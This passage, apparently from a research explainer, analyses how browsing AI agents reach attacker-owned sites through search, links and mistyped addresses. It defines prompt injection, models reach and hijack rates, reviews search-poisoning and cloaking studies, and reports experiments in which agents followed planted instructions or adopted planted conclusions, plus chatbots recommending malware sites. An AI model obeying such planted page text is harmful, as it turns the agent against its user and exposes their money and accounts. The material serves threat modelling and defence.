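# How browsing agents reach attacker-owned websites: search results, links and wrong addresses

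## How an agent reaches a website, and what an attacker needs

A browsing agent is an AI system that searches the web, opens pages and sometimes acts on them to carry out a user's task. A user might ask it to compare three insurance policies, find out when a museum opens, or book a flight. A language model selects each action, and the software around it fetches pages, clicks and types. Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik (2025), in *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents*, describe a loop in which the agent observes a page, reasons about the next step, acts, and observes the resulting page, until the task is finished.

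Many of the pages an agent reads in this loop come from people the user has never heard of. Anyone can put up a website, including someone who hopes to mislead agents that read it. But a hostile page can only mislead an agent that visits it, and on an ordinary task nobody sends the agent there on purpose, so something else has to lead it there.

### How an agent gets its pages

Agents get pages through tools, which differ in how much they show the model before it chooses a page. Some search tools return a list of addresses, each with a title and a snippet (a line or two of the page's text). The model picks an address and calls another tool to open it. OpenAI's developer guide *Web search* describes searching, opening a page and finding text within a page as three separate actions. OpenAI also lets developers see every address the model consulted. That list is often longer than the list of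 sources cited in the answer, so someone who checks only the citations may miss part of what the agent read.

Other tools don't have the model choose which results to read. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, basic search loads every result into the model's context, the text it works from when writing, so the model reads each result before it can judge whether it is useful. Newer versions let the model write code that filters the results first, so that only the relevant parts enter the context. Microsoft's *Web search* describes an even simpler mode, in which the model passes the user's query directly to the search tool and bases its answer on the top-ranked sources.

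Other agents drive a browser, clicking links and filling in forms. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) sorts these by where the browser runs. An agent in a browser extension works inside the user's own browser, with its open tabs and logged-in accounts. Others start a clean browser on the user's machine, or use a remote browser with no access to those tabs or accounts. Where the browser runs has little effect on how the agent reaches a page, but it greatly affects what a hostile page can do afterwards. Browser agents also differ in whether they read a filtered version of the page's code, screenshots, or the accessibility tree, a structured outline of the kind screen readers use. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for detecting attacks on web pages, points out that converting a page from one form to another can remove or alter hostile text. A page that endangers one agent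 may therefore be harmless to another.

Retrieval is the step in which a search tool selects pages for a query and passes their text or addresses to the agent. The number of searches varies widely with the task. Anthropic's guide estimates one to three for a single fact and ten or more for a comparison. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives tens to hundreds of rounds as typical for agents that write long research reports.

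### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in content an AI system reads, written to make the system follow the attacker instead of the user. A page about train times might include a sentence, perhaps invisible to people, that addresses any AI reading the page and asks for something the user never wanted. The attack works because the agent sends the page's content to the model along with the user's task, and Shapira and colleagues say that models cannot reliably distinguish legitimate from malicious input. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection when the text arrives through outside content. In the definition in *IPI-proxy* (2026), the model follows the planted instructions as though the legitimate user had issued them. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's conversation. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes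 that the attacker only needs to be able to place content somewhere in the agent's surroundings, such as a web page, an email, a document or a database record.

A hostile page can also influence an agent without giving it instructions. Luo and colleagues tested an attack in which the planted pages only introduced a made-up standard for comparing products. Across 3,520 sandboxed research runs, the attacker's product became the top pick in 16% to 28% of reports, while ordinary prompt injection on the same budget had almost no effect. So "obeying" an attacker has to include reaching a conclusion the attacker planted, as well as following a planted command.

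### Which pages count as attacker-owned

An attacker-owned page is a page on a domain the attacker registered and fully controls. *SecureWebArena* (2025), a security benchmark for web agents, gives one of its attackers roughly this level of control. That attacker can change a site's structure, styling and text and make pop-ups appear, but cannot access the browser's address bar or the agent's system instructions. Someone who only sells goods or writes reviews on a shopping platform cannot restructure the page or make a pop-up appear, and *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark set on e-commerce sites, argues that tests which grant those powers overstate the threat. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) also objects to tests that give the attacker too much power.

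That complaint is fair for a shopping platform, where a reviewer controls only one text box, though on a large shop many people will see it. Attackers who own the domain can realistically control the whole page, but a new domain starts with no visitors.

Luo and colleagues rank attackers by strength. Their most commonly assumed attacker can publish pages but doesn't know what users will ask or how to control search ranking. A stronger attacker can edit pages on other people's sites that already appear in search results, such as forum threads or encyclopedia entries. The strongest can insert entries into the results themselves, for instance by buying advertisements or compromising the service that passes results along. An attacker who relies on their own pages belongs in the weakest group unless they also buy advertisements.

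The definition gets harder to apply at the edges, and four cases come up often enough to settle in advance.

A hacked site is not attacker-owned, because someone else registered the domain and can remove the intruder, even if the intruder controls everything on the site. The distinction matters because a hacked page keeps whatever reputation the site had with search engines and the people who link to it, while a new domain has none.

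An expired domain that an attacker re-registers fully meets the definition of attacker-owned. It is an unusual case, though, because old links on other sites may still lead to it. Since the domain is not new, a claim about new pages may not hold for it.

A free subdomain on a hosting service is the hardest case to classify. The attacker designs the entire page, but the hosting company owns the domain and can delete the page. Strictly, this is a page on someone else's site, but in practice it is much like an attacker-owned one. The main difference is how filters treat it. When a developer enters a domain in the filter of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the entry automatically covers all subdomains, so permitting the hosting company's domain permits every customer's subdomain. It makes sense to count such pages separately where the data allow it.

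A code repository is a post on someone else's site, because the attacker writes the files and the description while the platform supplies the address, layout and buttons. *Prismata* (2026), a defence against injections on otherwise harmless sites, would class it as user content, as distinct from hosted sellers' listings and external material such as advertisements. If the repository links to a page the attacker owns, the repository is part of the route and the linked page is the destination.

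### From a page to an obeyed instruction

An attack that relies on search succeeds only if five things happen in order. The page must exist. A search engine must index it, meaning that its crawler visits the page and stores a record of it. The page must appear in the results of a search the agent runs for the user's task. The agent must then read the page and follow the attacker's instructions in it. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter version of this chain (query, retrieval, action) and notes that most tests of prompt injection start with the hostile text already in the model's input.

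Some tools load every search result into the context, so listing and reading happen at once and the agent cannot skip a bad result before reading it. The page the crawler indexed may also differ from the page the agent reads, because a site's owner can use cloaking, which means serving different content to different visitors, for example a harmless page to a scanner and a hostile one to everyone else. In search poisoning, also called SEO poisoning after "search engine optimization", an attacker manipulates a search engine so that harmful pages rank among its unpaid results. An attacker can also buy an advertisement that puts the same page on the results screen without manipulating the ranking.

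Search is one of three routes to a website. The agent may also follow a link from a page it already has open, in which case the attacker needs a link on a page the agent visits but no search ranking. Finally, the agent may go directly to a wrong address. The user may have mistyped it, or the model may have produced it from memory, and an attacker may have registered the domain at that address. Many such domains are lookalike domains, whose names imitate a known one. Typosquatting is the kind that relies on typing errors.

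Tools differ in which routes they allow. Anthropic's fetch tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, whether in the user's messages, search results, pages fetched earlier, or the output of certain other tools. Anthropic adopted this rule to make it harder for an attacker to steal data by putting it in an address, but it also stops the model from visiting an address it has made up. The tool can still open a wrong address that the user mistyped. Browser agents commonly have a function that opens any address, so all three routes are open to them.

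### Reach rate, hijack rate and end-to-end rate

Two numbers describe how exposed an agent is. The reach rate is the share of ordinary tasks in which attacker-owned content enters what the agent reads. The hijack rate is the share of cases in which the agent does what the attacker wants, given that it has read the content. Multiplying them gives the end-to-end rate, the share of ordinary tasks that end in the attacker's favour:

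end-to-end rate = reach rate × hijack rate

In an invented example, an agent obeys half of the hostile pages it reads, a hijack rate of 50%, and meets one such page in every 1,000 tasks. The end-to-end rate is then 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005, or one successful attack in 2,000 tasks. A user who gives the agent five tasks a day would wait more than a year, on average, for the first successful attack. A company whose agents carry out 10 million tasks a day would see 5,000 a day. People who disagree about whether the risk is "small" are sometimes considering different scales, such as one user and a whole company.

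The average can also hide large differences in risk between tasks. If, in the same invented example, all the hostile encounters occurred in 1% of tasks (such as searches for obscure software), the reach rate for those tasks would be one in ten and the end-to-end rate one in 20, while all other tasks would carry no risk. The reach rate also depends on how many pages the agent reads. Suppose each page has a one in 10,000 chance of being attacker-owned, independently of the others. A task that reads *n* pages then has a reach rate of 1 − 0.9999^*n*, or about one in 1,000 for ten pages and one in 50 for 200.

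Researchers have measured the two parts separately, though seldom on the open web. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) planted misleading text in the records of simulated apps and reported what they call exposure, the share of runs in which the text reached the agent. Exposure resembles a reach rate, but they deliberately directed the agent toward the text, in most scenarios by adding a sentence to the task that told it to read the user's messages. Their figures therefore don't measure how often an agent would encounter such text in ordinary browsing.

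*Voluntary Servitude* (2026) measured how often browser agents are hijacked once they reach an attacker's page. The experimenters put a single poisoned review page on a domain they controlled and asked four commercial browser agents for a recommendation, 20 times per attack. The page was in front of the agent every time, so the reach rate was fixed at 100%. Their attack, which exploits the way models respond to safety warnings, got Microsoft Edge with Copilot to choose the attacker's listing in every trial, Perplexity's Comet in 60% and OpenAI's Codex browser in 20%. Plain injected instructions worked in 20% of trials on Edge and in none on the other two. On Brave's assistant, the two attacks did equally well. In a separate test with a retrieval system, more selective retrieval let the poisoned page through less often, but the agent was just as easy to sway when the page did get through.

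A hijack rate means very little without the model, the attack and the definition of success. *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, records engagement with injected content separately from completion of the attacker's goal. Pop-up attacks drew engagement in 52.4% of cases but achieved their goal in only 17.1%. Results also vary by model. Across the four kinds of attack that work through the web page, engagement never exceeded 5.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol or 2.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

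Multiplying the success rates of each step in an attack gives a valid end-to-end figure only if each rate is conditional on the step before. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), which studies attacks that plant false memories in AI agents, multiplies three such rates: how often the agent stores the false memory, how often it retrieves a memory it has stored, and how often it uses one it has retrieved. For websites, the reach rate and the hijack rate should likewise describe the same page. The page that ranks best may be poor at hijacking agents, and the most effective hijacking wording may be on a page that never ranks. Multiplying the highest reach rate from one experiment by the highest hijack rate from another therefore gives a figure that doesn't describe any actual page.

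### The argument from search ranking

If reach rates are very low, even an agent that obeys most of what it reads will seldom come to harm from attacker-owned pages. One argument that they are low rests on the way search works. It has four premises:

1. Search tools mostly show agents established sites.
2. A new attacker-owned page seldom gets into the results an agent receives, at a cost the attacker can bear.
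3. If a search does list such a page, the agent passes it over.
4. Search is the main route by which agents come to unfamiliar sites.

Therefore agents on ordinary tasks seldom reach attacker-owned pages.

Premise 1 describes what agents see now, which might be reassuring only because few attackers have tried to change it. Premise 2 covers what happens when an attacker does try. It needs the words "at a cost the attacker can bear" because a page that costs more to promote than it can earn is not much of a threat from anyone who wants money. Premise 3 matters if an attacker's page gets into the search results anyway, since the agent may still pass it over. Its meaning depends on the search tool more than that of the other premises. If the model reads everything the search returns, it can pass a page over only by ignoring what it has already read, and the page still counts towards the reach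 rate. Premise 4 extends the argument from search to agents in general. Without it, the first three premises could be true and the conclusion false, because agents might often arrive by links or wrong addresses instead.

Testing any of this requires measuring how established or hostile a site is, and the usual measures are rough. Researchers often measure how established a site is by its Tranco rank, which is its domain's place in a public research list of popular sites. A lower number means a more popular site. To measure hostility, they often count flagged domains, which security vendors have marked as malicious for any kind of harm. This count can include legitimate sites that were hacked, and it misses attacker-owned pages that nobody has reported yet.

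## Search poisoning aimed at people

Attackers were pushing harmful pages up search rankings long before browsing agents existed, and several research groups measured how well it worked. Their studies bear mainly on premise 2, that a new attacker-owned page seldom gets into search results at a cost the attacker can bear. Most of the measurements cover Google between 2007 and 2013, so the percentages are out of date. The findings about who owned the pages that ranked are still useful, because an attacker today faces the same choice between registering a domain and breaking into someone else's website.

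### Why a new domain ranks badly

A search engine finds pages that match a query, largely by comparing words, and then ranks them. John, Yu and colleagues explain in *deSEO*, a 2011 study of search poisoning, that words in a page's title and address carry extra weight because they usually summarise the content. Because the page's owner chooses all of these words, an attacker can fill a page with popular search terms, visible or hidden, to make it look relevant to almost any query.

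Links from other sites are harder to get. Many search engines use some variant of PageRank, an algorithm that scores a page by how many pages link to it and how high those pages score. The score represents the chance that someone clicking links at random would end up on the page. No other sites link to a newly registered domain, so the random clicker almost never gets there. The attacker can register a hundred more domains and link them all together, which makes a link farm, but these links add little because the new pages also have very low scores.

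Attackers get round this by running many sites or by breaking into established ones. A campaign typically runs thousands of sites in unison, according to *Search + Seizure* (Wang, Der and colleagues, 2014). Some campaigns link their sites to one another to imitate the structure of a reputable site. Others break into existing sites and use the reputation those sites already have. John and colleagues describe hacked servers as effectively free for the attacker.

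### Hacked sites, redirection and cloaking

An attacker who hacks a site for its standing with search engines still has to send its visitors on to a shop, because someone who searches for a painkiller and lands on a university's parking page will leave at once. *Measuring and Analyzing Search-Redirection Attacks in the Illicit Online Prescription Drug Trade*, by Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, explains how attackers did this for illegal online pharmacies.

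The attacker's code on the hacked server answers each request according to who seems to be making it. It sends a search engine's crawler the site's original text together with many links to sites the attacker is promoting. It redirects anyone who clicked through from a relevant search to a pharmacy, often through an intermediary site. Everyone else gets the original page, including the site's own staff, who type in the address, see nothing wrong and so don't remove the code. The code could recognise searchers because browsers at the time reported the address of the page a visitor had come from, and for a Google search that address contained the search terms.

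Search engines usually demote sites they catch cloaking this way, so attackers changed their methods. Some used cookies to tell real browsers from crawlers. Wang and colleagues found sellers of counterfeit luxury goods using a version that can send the same code to everyone. When a full browser runs the code, a shop covers the entire window, but a crawler that only reads the code finds an ordinary page full of keywords. Search engines can't easily detect the hidden shop because rendering every web page in a full browser would take a lot of computing power.

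### One malware campaign from start to finish

John and colleagues followed a campaign that began in August 2010 and ran for about ten weeks. They could read the attackers' scripts because some of the hacked servers let anyone download them.

The attackers broke into more than 5,000 websites, probably through known flaws in a program for running online shops. On each site they installed a script that produced close to 8,000 pages, one for every search phrase on a list. Together, the lists held 20,145 distinct phrases, most of which came from Google's trending searches and Bing's related searches. The attackers used 2,018 of the 2,125 phrases that Google listed as trending over four months of 2010.

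To make a page look relevant, the script searched Google for the phrase and combined snippets from the results with pictures from Bing. It then added 45 links to similar pages, 40 on the same server and five on other hacked sites. Crawlers visited almost half of the hacked sites within four hours of the break-in and nearly 85% within a day. The attackers may have submitted the pages to the search engines themselves, or the dense links may have attracted the crawlers.

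A person who clicked one of these results saw what looked like a video player. Moving the mouse over it triggered a redirect, which hid the next step from crawlers because they don't move a mouse. After one or more further redirects, the visitor reached a fake antivirus scan that reported infections and offered a program to remove them, which was itself the malware. John and colleagues estimated from the redirection server's logs that the campaign brought more than 81,000 visitors to the fake scan. Visits dropped sharply in early September, probably because browsers had blacklisted the redirection server. Within days the attackers moved it to another domain and the visits resumed.

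The server behind the fake scan used 191 domains over the period. The attackers could lose any of these domains without much harm, because the hacked sites appeared in the search results and sent visitors on to them.

### How much of search attackers had poisoned

The published figures range from about 1% to nearly 60%, largely because the researchers searched for different things.

The lowest figure comes from *All Your iFRAMEs Point to Us* (Provos, Mavrommatis and colleagues, 2008), which reports that approximately 1.3% of queries to Google returned at least one malicious address. Two of the four authors worked at Google, and the study could draw on the queries that people typed. From January to October 2007, their software scored about a billion pages a day and picked out roughly a million suspicious ones. They opened these in virtual machines running an unpatched copy of Internet Explorer,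 and marked a page as malicious if the visit altered the machine and an antivirus scanner flagged what the page had sent. They found more than 3 million malicious addresses on over 180,000 sites.

That makes it the best available figure for ordinary searching in this period, but it measures drive-by downloads rather than search poisoning. These downloads infect a vulnerable browser as soon as it opens a page, and the figure includes them however the page came to be in the results. Many of the pages belonged to legitimate sites that attackers had hijacked. About 6,000 of the million addresses that appeared most often in Google's results belonged to sites that served malware at some point in the study. The true share of queries may have been higher, because the first filter caught only around 60% of malicious pages.

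In February 2011 John and colleagues searched Google and Bing by hand for 120 phrases and checked the first 100 results for addresses that matched known campaigns. They found at least one match for 36% of the phrases. This sample is much less typical than Google's, because half of the phrases were trending searches, which attackers favoured, and the other half came from addresses the researchers already knew to be malicious. The matches were also spread over ten pages of results, most of which few people open. All but one of the searches that produced a match were on Google.

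Drug searches gave the highest figures. Leontiadis, Moore and Christin sent 218 drug-related queries to Google every day between April 2010 and February 2011, with a break of a few weeks, and stored the top 64 results for each. About a third of the results were hacked sites set up to redirect visitors to pharmacies. Their later paper, *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning* (2014), reports that the share of results actively redirecting rose from around 30% in late 2010 to nearly 60% in late 2012, then fell by roughly 20 percentage points in 2013. Licensed pharmacies made up 0.2% of results.

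Hacked sites that redirected visitors were the largest group of results whatever the searcher seemed to want, so the problem was not limited to people looking for illegal drugs. Only 26 of the 218 queries plainly sought drugs without a prescription, and 75 were innocent questions such as "prozac side effects".

Infections stayed in the search results longer on hacked sites with better reputations. In the 2011 study, they lasted a median of 17 days on sites with the lowest PageRank score, compared with 153 days on sites scoring seven or more. Leontiadis and colleagues also estimated each site's impact by adding up its appearances, each weighted by 0.5^((*r* − 1)/10), where *r* is its position, so that a result ten places lower counts half as much. University and college sites ending in .edu were 6% of the hacked sites but accounted for 35% of the impact.

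None of these hacked sites is attacker-owned. The closest thing to an attacker-owned page in the drug results is an unlicensed pharmacy's own website, and such sites ranked well. They made up 17% of results from late 2010 to September 2013. In the earlier study, they held the top position 22% of the time and 14% of the places from second to tenth. This is evidence against premise 2, although a pharmacy's domain need not have been new, and hacked sites were linking to the pharmacies. Leontiadis and colleagues single out illicit queries, and ambiguous ones such as "buy ativan online", as those that returned the pharmacies' own sites in significant numbers. A person with an innocent question was more likely to find a hacked site.

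Ranking by reputation probably held new domains back, since attackers who could easily rank their own sites would have had less reason to break into universities. But it also led many attackers to hack other people's sites, where searchers were no safer. The argument that search ranking protects users applies only to pages attackers own. Even if it is sound, it doesn't cover hacked sites, which produced most of the poisoned drug results.

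### Demotion and seizure

In February 2011 Google changed its ranking to demote low-quality pages. Over the next month redirecting results for drug searches fell by 2.3%, but between April and June their share rose by 15.5%. Starting in October 2011, Google also withheld search terms from the sites people clicked on. This should have disabled code that relied on those terms, but redirecting results kept growing. Google had announced the change well in advance for the sake of legitimate sites, so attackers also knew about it beforehand.

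The decline in 2013 came after major browsers switched to encrypted search by default, which hid the search terms more thoroughly. Leontiadis and colleagues think it is plausible that the old redirection code then stopped working for much of the public, but they don't claim to have shown cause and effect. As redirections fell, direct links to unlicensed pharmacies became more common. The median clean-up time fell from about 30 days in 2010 to about 15 days by late 2013, while the number of hacked sites grew considerably.

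Wang and colleagues studied the market for counterfeit luxury goods, where brand owners can also go to court to have a domain seized. Over eight months they collected 2.8 million poisoned Google results across 16 categories of goods and traced much of the activity to 52 campaigns. When they searched for "cheap louis vuitton", seven of the ten results led to shops selling fakes.

Registering a domain costs a few dollars, but the legal process to seize it can cost 50 to 100 times as much. An attacker can register a domain in minutes and, according to Wang and colleagues, have it ranking within 24 hours, while the brand owner waits days or weeks for a judge to take up the case. To save money, brand owners tended to seize domains in batches of hundreds or thousands, which left each shop online for longer. Google's warning label for hacked sites usually appeared only on a result for the site's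 home page, but the attackers' pages were usually deeper in the site. Wang and colleagues concluded that the existing measures had limited impact.

The 24-hour figure comes from earlier work on a campaign that already controlled a network of hacked sites and could point them at whatever it wanted to promote. It probably doesn't apply to an attacker with one new domain and no network. Attackers who had such a network could easily afford domains. A fake handbag that cost as little as $20 to make sold for about $250, so a single sale could pay for dozens of them.

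### Narrow queries

An attacker can also avoid strong competition by choosing a query that few pages answer. In John and colleagues' test on Google, 27 of the 60 phrases taken from malicious addresses returned a malicious link, compared with 16 of the 60 trending phrases. They suggest that fewer pages match the less popular phrases, which makes it easier for a malicious page to rank near the top. The comparison is somewhat biased towards that explanation, because the researchers already knew that attackers had targeted the first set.

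The security company ReliaQuest gives the example of a search for "army award ceremony protocol pdf", which could lead to a fake download page carrying Solarmarker, a program that steals information. The query suits the attack because few established sites are likely to have a page on such a narrow subject, and because someone who types it expects to download a file.

In drug searches, by contrast, hacked redirecting sites appeared about as often for popular queries as for obscure ones. Pharmacies' own sites appeared more often for the popular ones, averaging 54 addresses for each of the most popular queries and 24 for each of the least popular. Attackers seem willing to compete for a popular query when it leads directly to sales. Narrow queries are easier to rank for, but a query with little traffic is only worth poisoning if each visitor is valuable or the page costs almost nothing to produce.

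### Fake download sites in 2026

In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported a campaign in which attackers chose victims by the software they searched for. The attackers imitated six PC utilities, including HWMonitor and CrystalDiskInfo, because people who use such programs often own powerful graphics cards, which can be used to mine cryptocurrency.

Someone searching for one of the utilities could find a lookalike site among the results. Its download button delivered an archive containing the real program and a malicious file. When the user launched the program, it also loaded the malicious file, which silently installed ScreenConnect, a legitimate remote-access tool. The attackers then used ScreenConnect to put mining software on the machine. Microsoft has linked more than 150 domains to the campaign since March 2026. The archives were hosted separately from the lookalike domains, on subdomains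 of a dynamic DNS service, which lets customers set up addresses under a domain they don't own.

In this recent campaign, attackers got their own lookalike sites into the search results for the name of a real product. This challenges premise 2 more directly than most of the older studies do. Microsoft gives no figures for how high the sites ranked, how old they were or how many searches returned them, so the campaign is only weak evidence of how often this happens.

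AI chatbots seem to have recommended the same sites. In April 2026 Microsoft saw reports that people who asked chatbots where to download software had received links to the attackers' domains. Traffic data from VirusTotal, a service that scans files and web addresses for malware, also suggested that some visitors may have come from chatbots. Microsoft states in the introduction to its report that chatbots directed users to the sites, but in the detailed account it says only that users "may have been directed" there this way. It says the example response it published doesn't indicate a systemic problem with any particular AI service.

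Microsoft didn't establish how the domains got into the answers. A chatbot with a search tool may have found the poisoned results and passed them on to users. The attackers may instead have published material designed to influence AI systems. A model could also have produced an address without searching, though that seems less likely for domains that Microsoft only began identifying in March. Microsoft calls the pattern consistent with "AI search result poisoning", but referral data and sample answers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Better search ranking would help if the chatbot passed on poisoned results, but it might not help in the other two cases.

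### From clicking to reading

The victims of the mining campaign had to open the site, download the archive and run the program, even after a chatbot had recommended the site. The older attacks also needed people to take several steps after the page ranked, and most people didn't take them all. Leontiadis and colleagues calculated in 2011 that between 0.3% and 3% of web searches turned into sales for the pharmacies.

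An agent vulnerable to prompt injection can be compromised just by reading a page, and some search tools give it the page's text without a click. The nearest equivalent for people is the drive-by download, which infected a computer when its user opened a page. Drive-by downloads relied on browser flaws that the browser's maker could fix, but there is no comparable fix yet for a model that mistakes a page's text for instructions.

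Some of the old techniques would work less well on agents. Manipulated rankings affect an agent to the extent that its search tool uses the same index and ordering as a search engine for people. Redirection depends on how the agent opens the page. Code that redirects visitors only if they move the mouse or arrive from a Google results page may show the harmless original page to a tool that fetches the address directly. An agent that clicks through results in a full browser looks much more like a person, and the same code might well redirect it.

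Keyword stuffing could become more dangerous with browsing agents. In older attacks, the text written for crawlers only had to influence the ranking, and visitors often never saw it. If a search tool gives the model text from its index, the agent receives the crawler's version of the page, which could include hostile instructions that human visitors never see.

The rewards may also change which queries attackers compete for. The pharmacies chose search terms that would bring them customers, and the miners chose terms that would bring them graphics cards. An attacker's gain from an agent depends on what the user has allowed the agent to do, such as spend money or read email. A query that too few people typed to be worth poisoning might justify the price of a domain if agents with that kind of access search for it regularly.

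## Which websites agents are shown, cite and open

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a dentist who works on Saturdays. The search tool might return 40 addresses, and the agent might open three of the pages and cite two of them in its answer. Premise 1, that search tools mostly show agents established sites, concerns all 40 addresses, but much of the published data is about the pages that agents cite.

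A search tool returns a site when it passes the site's address, and sometimes its text, to the agent. The agent cites a site when it names it as a source in its answer, and opens a site when it fetches one of the site's pages or works on one in a browser. Depending on the search tool, an attacker needs the agent only to receive a page or also to open it. An attacker never needs the agent to cite the page, but citations are the easiest of the three for researchers to collect because they appear in the answer.

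### Returned sites

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of what search tools return. It covers 171,264 conversations donated by 613 recruited users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, who requested copies of their chat histories under European data protection law. The logs include the queries each model sent, the addresses that came back and the addresses in the answer, but not which pages the model opened. More than four-fifths of the conversations are from ChatGPT, and the figures for the other three come from about 100 users each.

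The table shows the averages that Amani and colleagues found for prompts on which the model searched the web.

| Platform | Queries per prompt | Addresses per query | Addresses per prompt | Share of returned addresses cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.1 | 14.1 | 43.2 | 13.3% |
| Claude | 1.8 | 9.2 | 16.6 | 19.9% |
| Grok | 4.6 | 9.0 | 40.7 | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek | 2.6 | 5.5 | 14.4 | 34.1% |

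The figure of 43 addresses per prompt for ChatGPT may be somewhat high, because it covers only the turns whose logs include the queries. The average across all of ChatGPT's searches was 28.

The number of addresses an agent sees also depends on how often it searches. Amani and colleagues took 1,000 opening prompts from the ChatGPT conversations, half of which had originally led to a search, and sent them to four models released between February and May 2026. GPT-5.3-chat searched in response to 140 prompts and received 4,940 addresses, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched in response to 825 and received 17,086, although GPT-5.3-chat received more each time it searched. Part of the gap in how often models search comes from the instructions companies give them. When the researchers gave an older OpenAI model, o4-mini, the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, the number of prompts that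 led it to search fell from 634 to 478. A developer can therefore change how many unfamiliar pages an agent sees without changing the model or the search engine.

Ten domains supplied 21.3% of the results ChatGPT's search returned in the donated conversations and 32.3% of Grok's. Reddit and YouTube led on both platforms. According to Amani and colleagues, neither site appeared in Claude's results, which had GitHub, Microsoft's technical documentation and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow near the top. Claude's users may ask more about programming, but the search systems also differ, since the preferred domains still varied between models when every model received the same 1,000 prompts.

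The sites at the top of the list are all established, which fits premise 1. Several of them publish whatever their users post, however, and anyone can open a Reddit account, including an attacker. A Reddit post is not an attacker-owned page, so agents could still read a lot of text by strangers even if premise 1 is true.

About 79% of ChatGPT's results and 68% of Grok's came from outside the top ten domains. We can't tell from the top-ten share how many of these results came from well-known sites, such as newspapers, government departments and major shops, and how many came from little-known sites.

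### Cited sites

Amani and colleagues also compared the Tranco ranks of returned and cited sites, and found that cited sites tend to be more popular. They show this in graphs and give no medians, so the size of the gap is hard to state. The gap was clearest for addresses that the model supplied from memory rather than from the search results. Those made up about 5% of ChatGPT's citations, and most pointed to Wikipedia.

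Another part of the study suggests that the less popular results matter even when the model leaves them out of its answer. The researchers split answers into individual claims and used a language model to check which pages supported each one. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims had no support in any cited page but did have support in a page that the search had returned and the answer never mentioned.

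That doesn't prove that the model took the claim from the uncited page, since it could have learned the fact in training. But the uncited sites are less popular on average, so someone who looks only at citations will think the sites the agent reads are more established than they are.

### AI search engines compared with Google and Bing

In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) collected the citations from six AI search engines, which write an answer and cite sources for it, and the first page of results from Google and Bing. They sent 55,936 queries in the summer of 2025. The AI engines were ChatGPT (running GPT-5 Instant), Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3, Perplexity, Google's AI Mode and Microsoft's Copilot Search. About a quarter of the queries were trending keywords from Google and X. Nearly all the rest were full questions,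 most of which Google had suggested as related to those keywords.

Of all the domains collected, 37% appeared only in the AI engines' answers, about a quarter appeared only in Google or Bing results, and 38% appeared in both. Part of the 37% comes from the design of the comparison rather than from AI engines searching a different web. Six AI engines will turn up more domains than two search engines. A site on Google's second page also counted as unique to AI engines if one of them cited it. Copilot alone supplied almost half of the AI engines' citations, so the pooled figure reflects Copilot more than the other five.

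The popularity results are more useful because Zhang and colleagues report them for each engine. The median Tranco rank was 746 for Google and 2,412 for Bing. For the AI engines, it was 713 for ChatGPT, 1,362 for Perplexity, 1,809 for AI Mode, 2,507 for Grok, 3,805 for Gemini and 3,912 for Copilot. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI engines other than ChatGPT tend to return less popular sites than ordinary search engines. This is true compared with Google, but Perplexity and AI Mode both had lower medians than Bing, meaning more popular sites.

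Even a median of 3,912 is far from obscure, so these figures appear to support premise 1, but they are less reliable than they seem for two reasons.

The medians almost certainly count a site each time it appears, so a frequently cited site such as Wikipedia carries more weight than a site cited once. If each domain counted only once, a median rank of 746 would allow at most about 1,500 domains, because only 746 can rank 746th or better. The study collected 124,287 domains in all. The means are much higher, from about 40,000 for ChatGPT to 69,000 for Copilot, because some citations go to sites far down the list.

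The medians also presumably leave out every site that has no rank. Tranco ranked only 45% to 57% of each engine's domains. A domain that an attacker registered recently would have no rank, and many legitimate small sites, such as those of dentists, wouldn't have one either. So the medians describe only about half of the domains, and a new attacker-owned page is less likely to be in that half.

But Google and Bing also returned many unranked domains. Tranco's list included 51% of Google's domains and 54% of Bing's, compared with 57% for ChatGPT and 45% for Grok. By that measure, AI engines don't return obscure sites much more often than ordinary search does. Unranked sites are also usually not hostile, and security vendors had flagged only about 0.4% of the domains in the study.

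The AI engines also follow the ordinary rankings to some extent. When an AI engine cited a domain that Google or Bing had listed for the same query, that domain was in first place more often than in any other position. It ranked first in 14.5% of cases on Google and 23.3% on Bing, compared with the 10% expected from an even spread over ten results.

### Why the two studies don't conflict

Amani and colleagues compared the sites each platform cited with the results that platform had received, and found that the cited sites were more popular than the average result. Zhang and colleagues compared AI engines' citations with Google's first page of results, and found that most of the engines cited less popular sites than Google returned. These findings are compatible because the two studies used different baselines.

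Suppose an AI engine's search tool returns sites with a median popularity rank of 8,000, and the model cites the better-known ones, with a median of 4,000. If Google's median for the same queries is 750, both findings hold, because the cited sites are more popular than the rest of the tool's results but less popular than Google's.

If models tend to cite the more popular of the sites they receive, the full set of returned sites is less popular than Zhang and colleagues' medians suggest, though neither group measured this. ChatGPT's median of 713 is close to Google's 746, but ChatGPT's covers only the sites the model selected, while Google's covers the results before anyone has clicked. The sites that reached ChatGPT's context were therefore probably less established than those on Google's first page. This inference needs a direct test because it combines two data sets that cover different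 periods and models, with only ChatGPT and Grok in both.

### Opened sites

For agents that act in a browser, the relevant record is the site where the agent does its work. The largest published study, *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), covers Perplexity's browser Comet from July to October 2025. It uses Perplexity's own data, and all but one of its authors work at the company. The researchers randomly sampled 100,000 people who had used Comet's agent and classified every task those people gave it, including the website where the agent carried it out.

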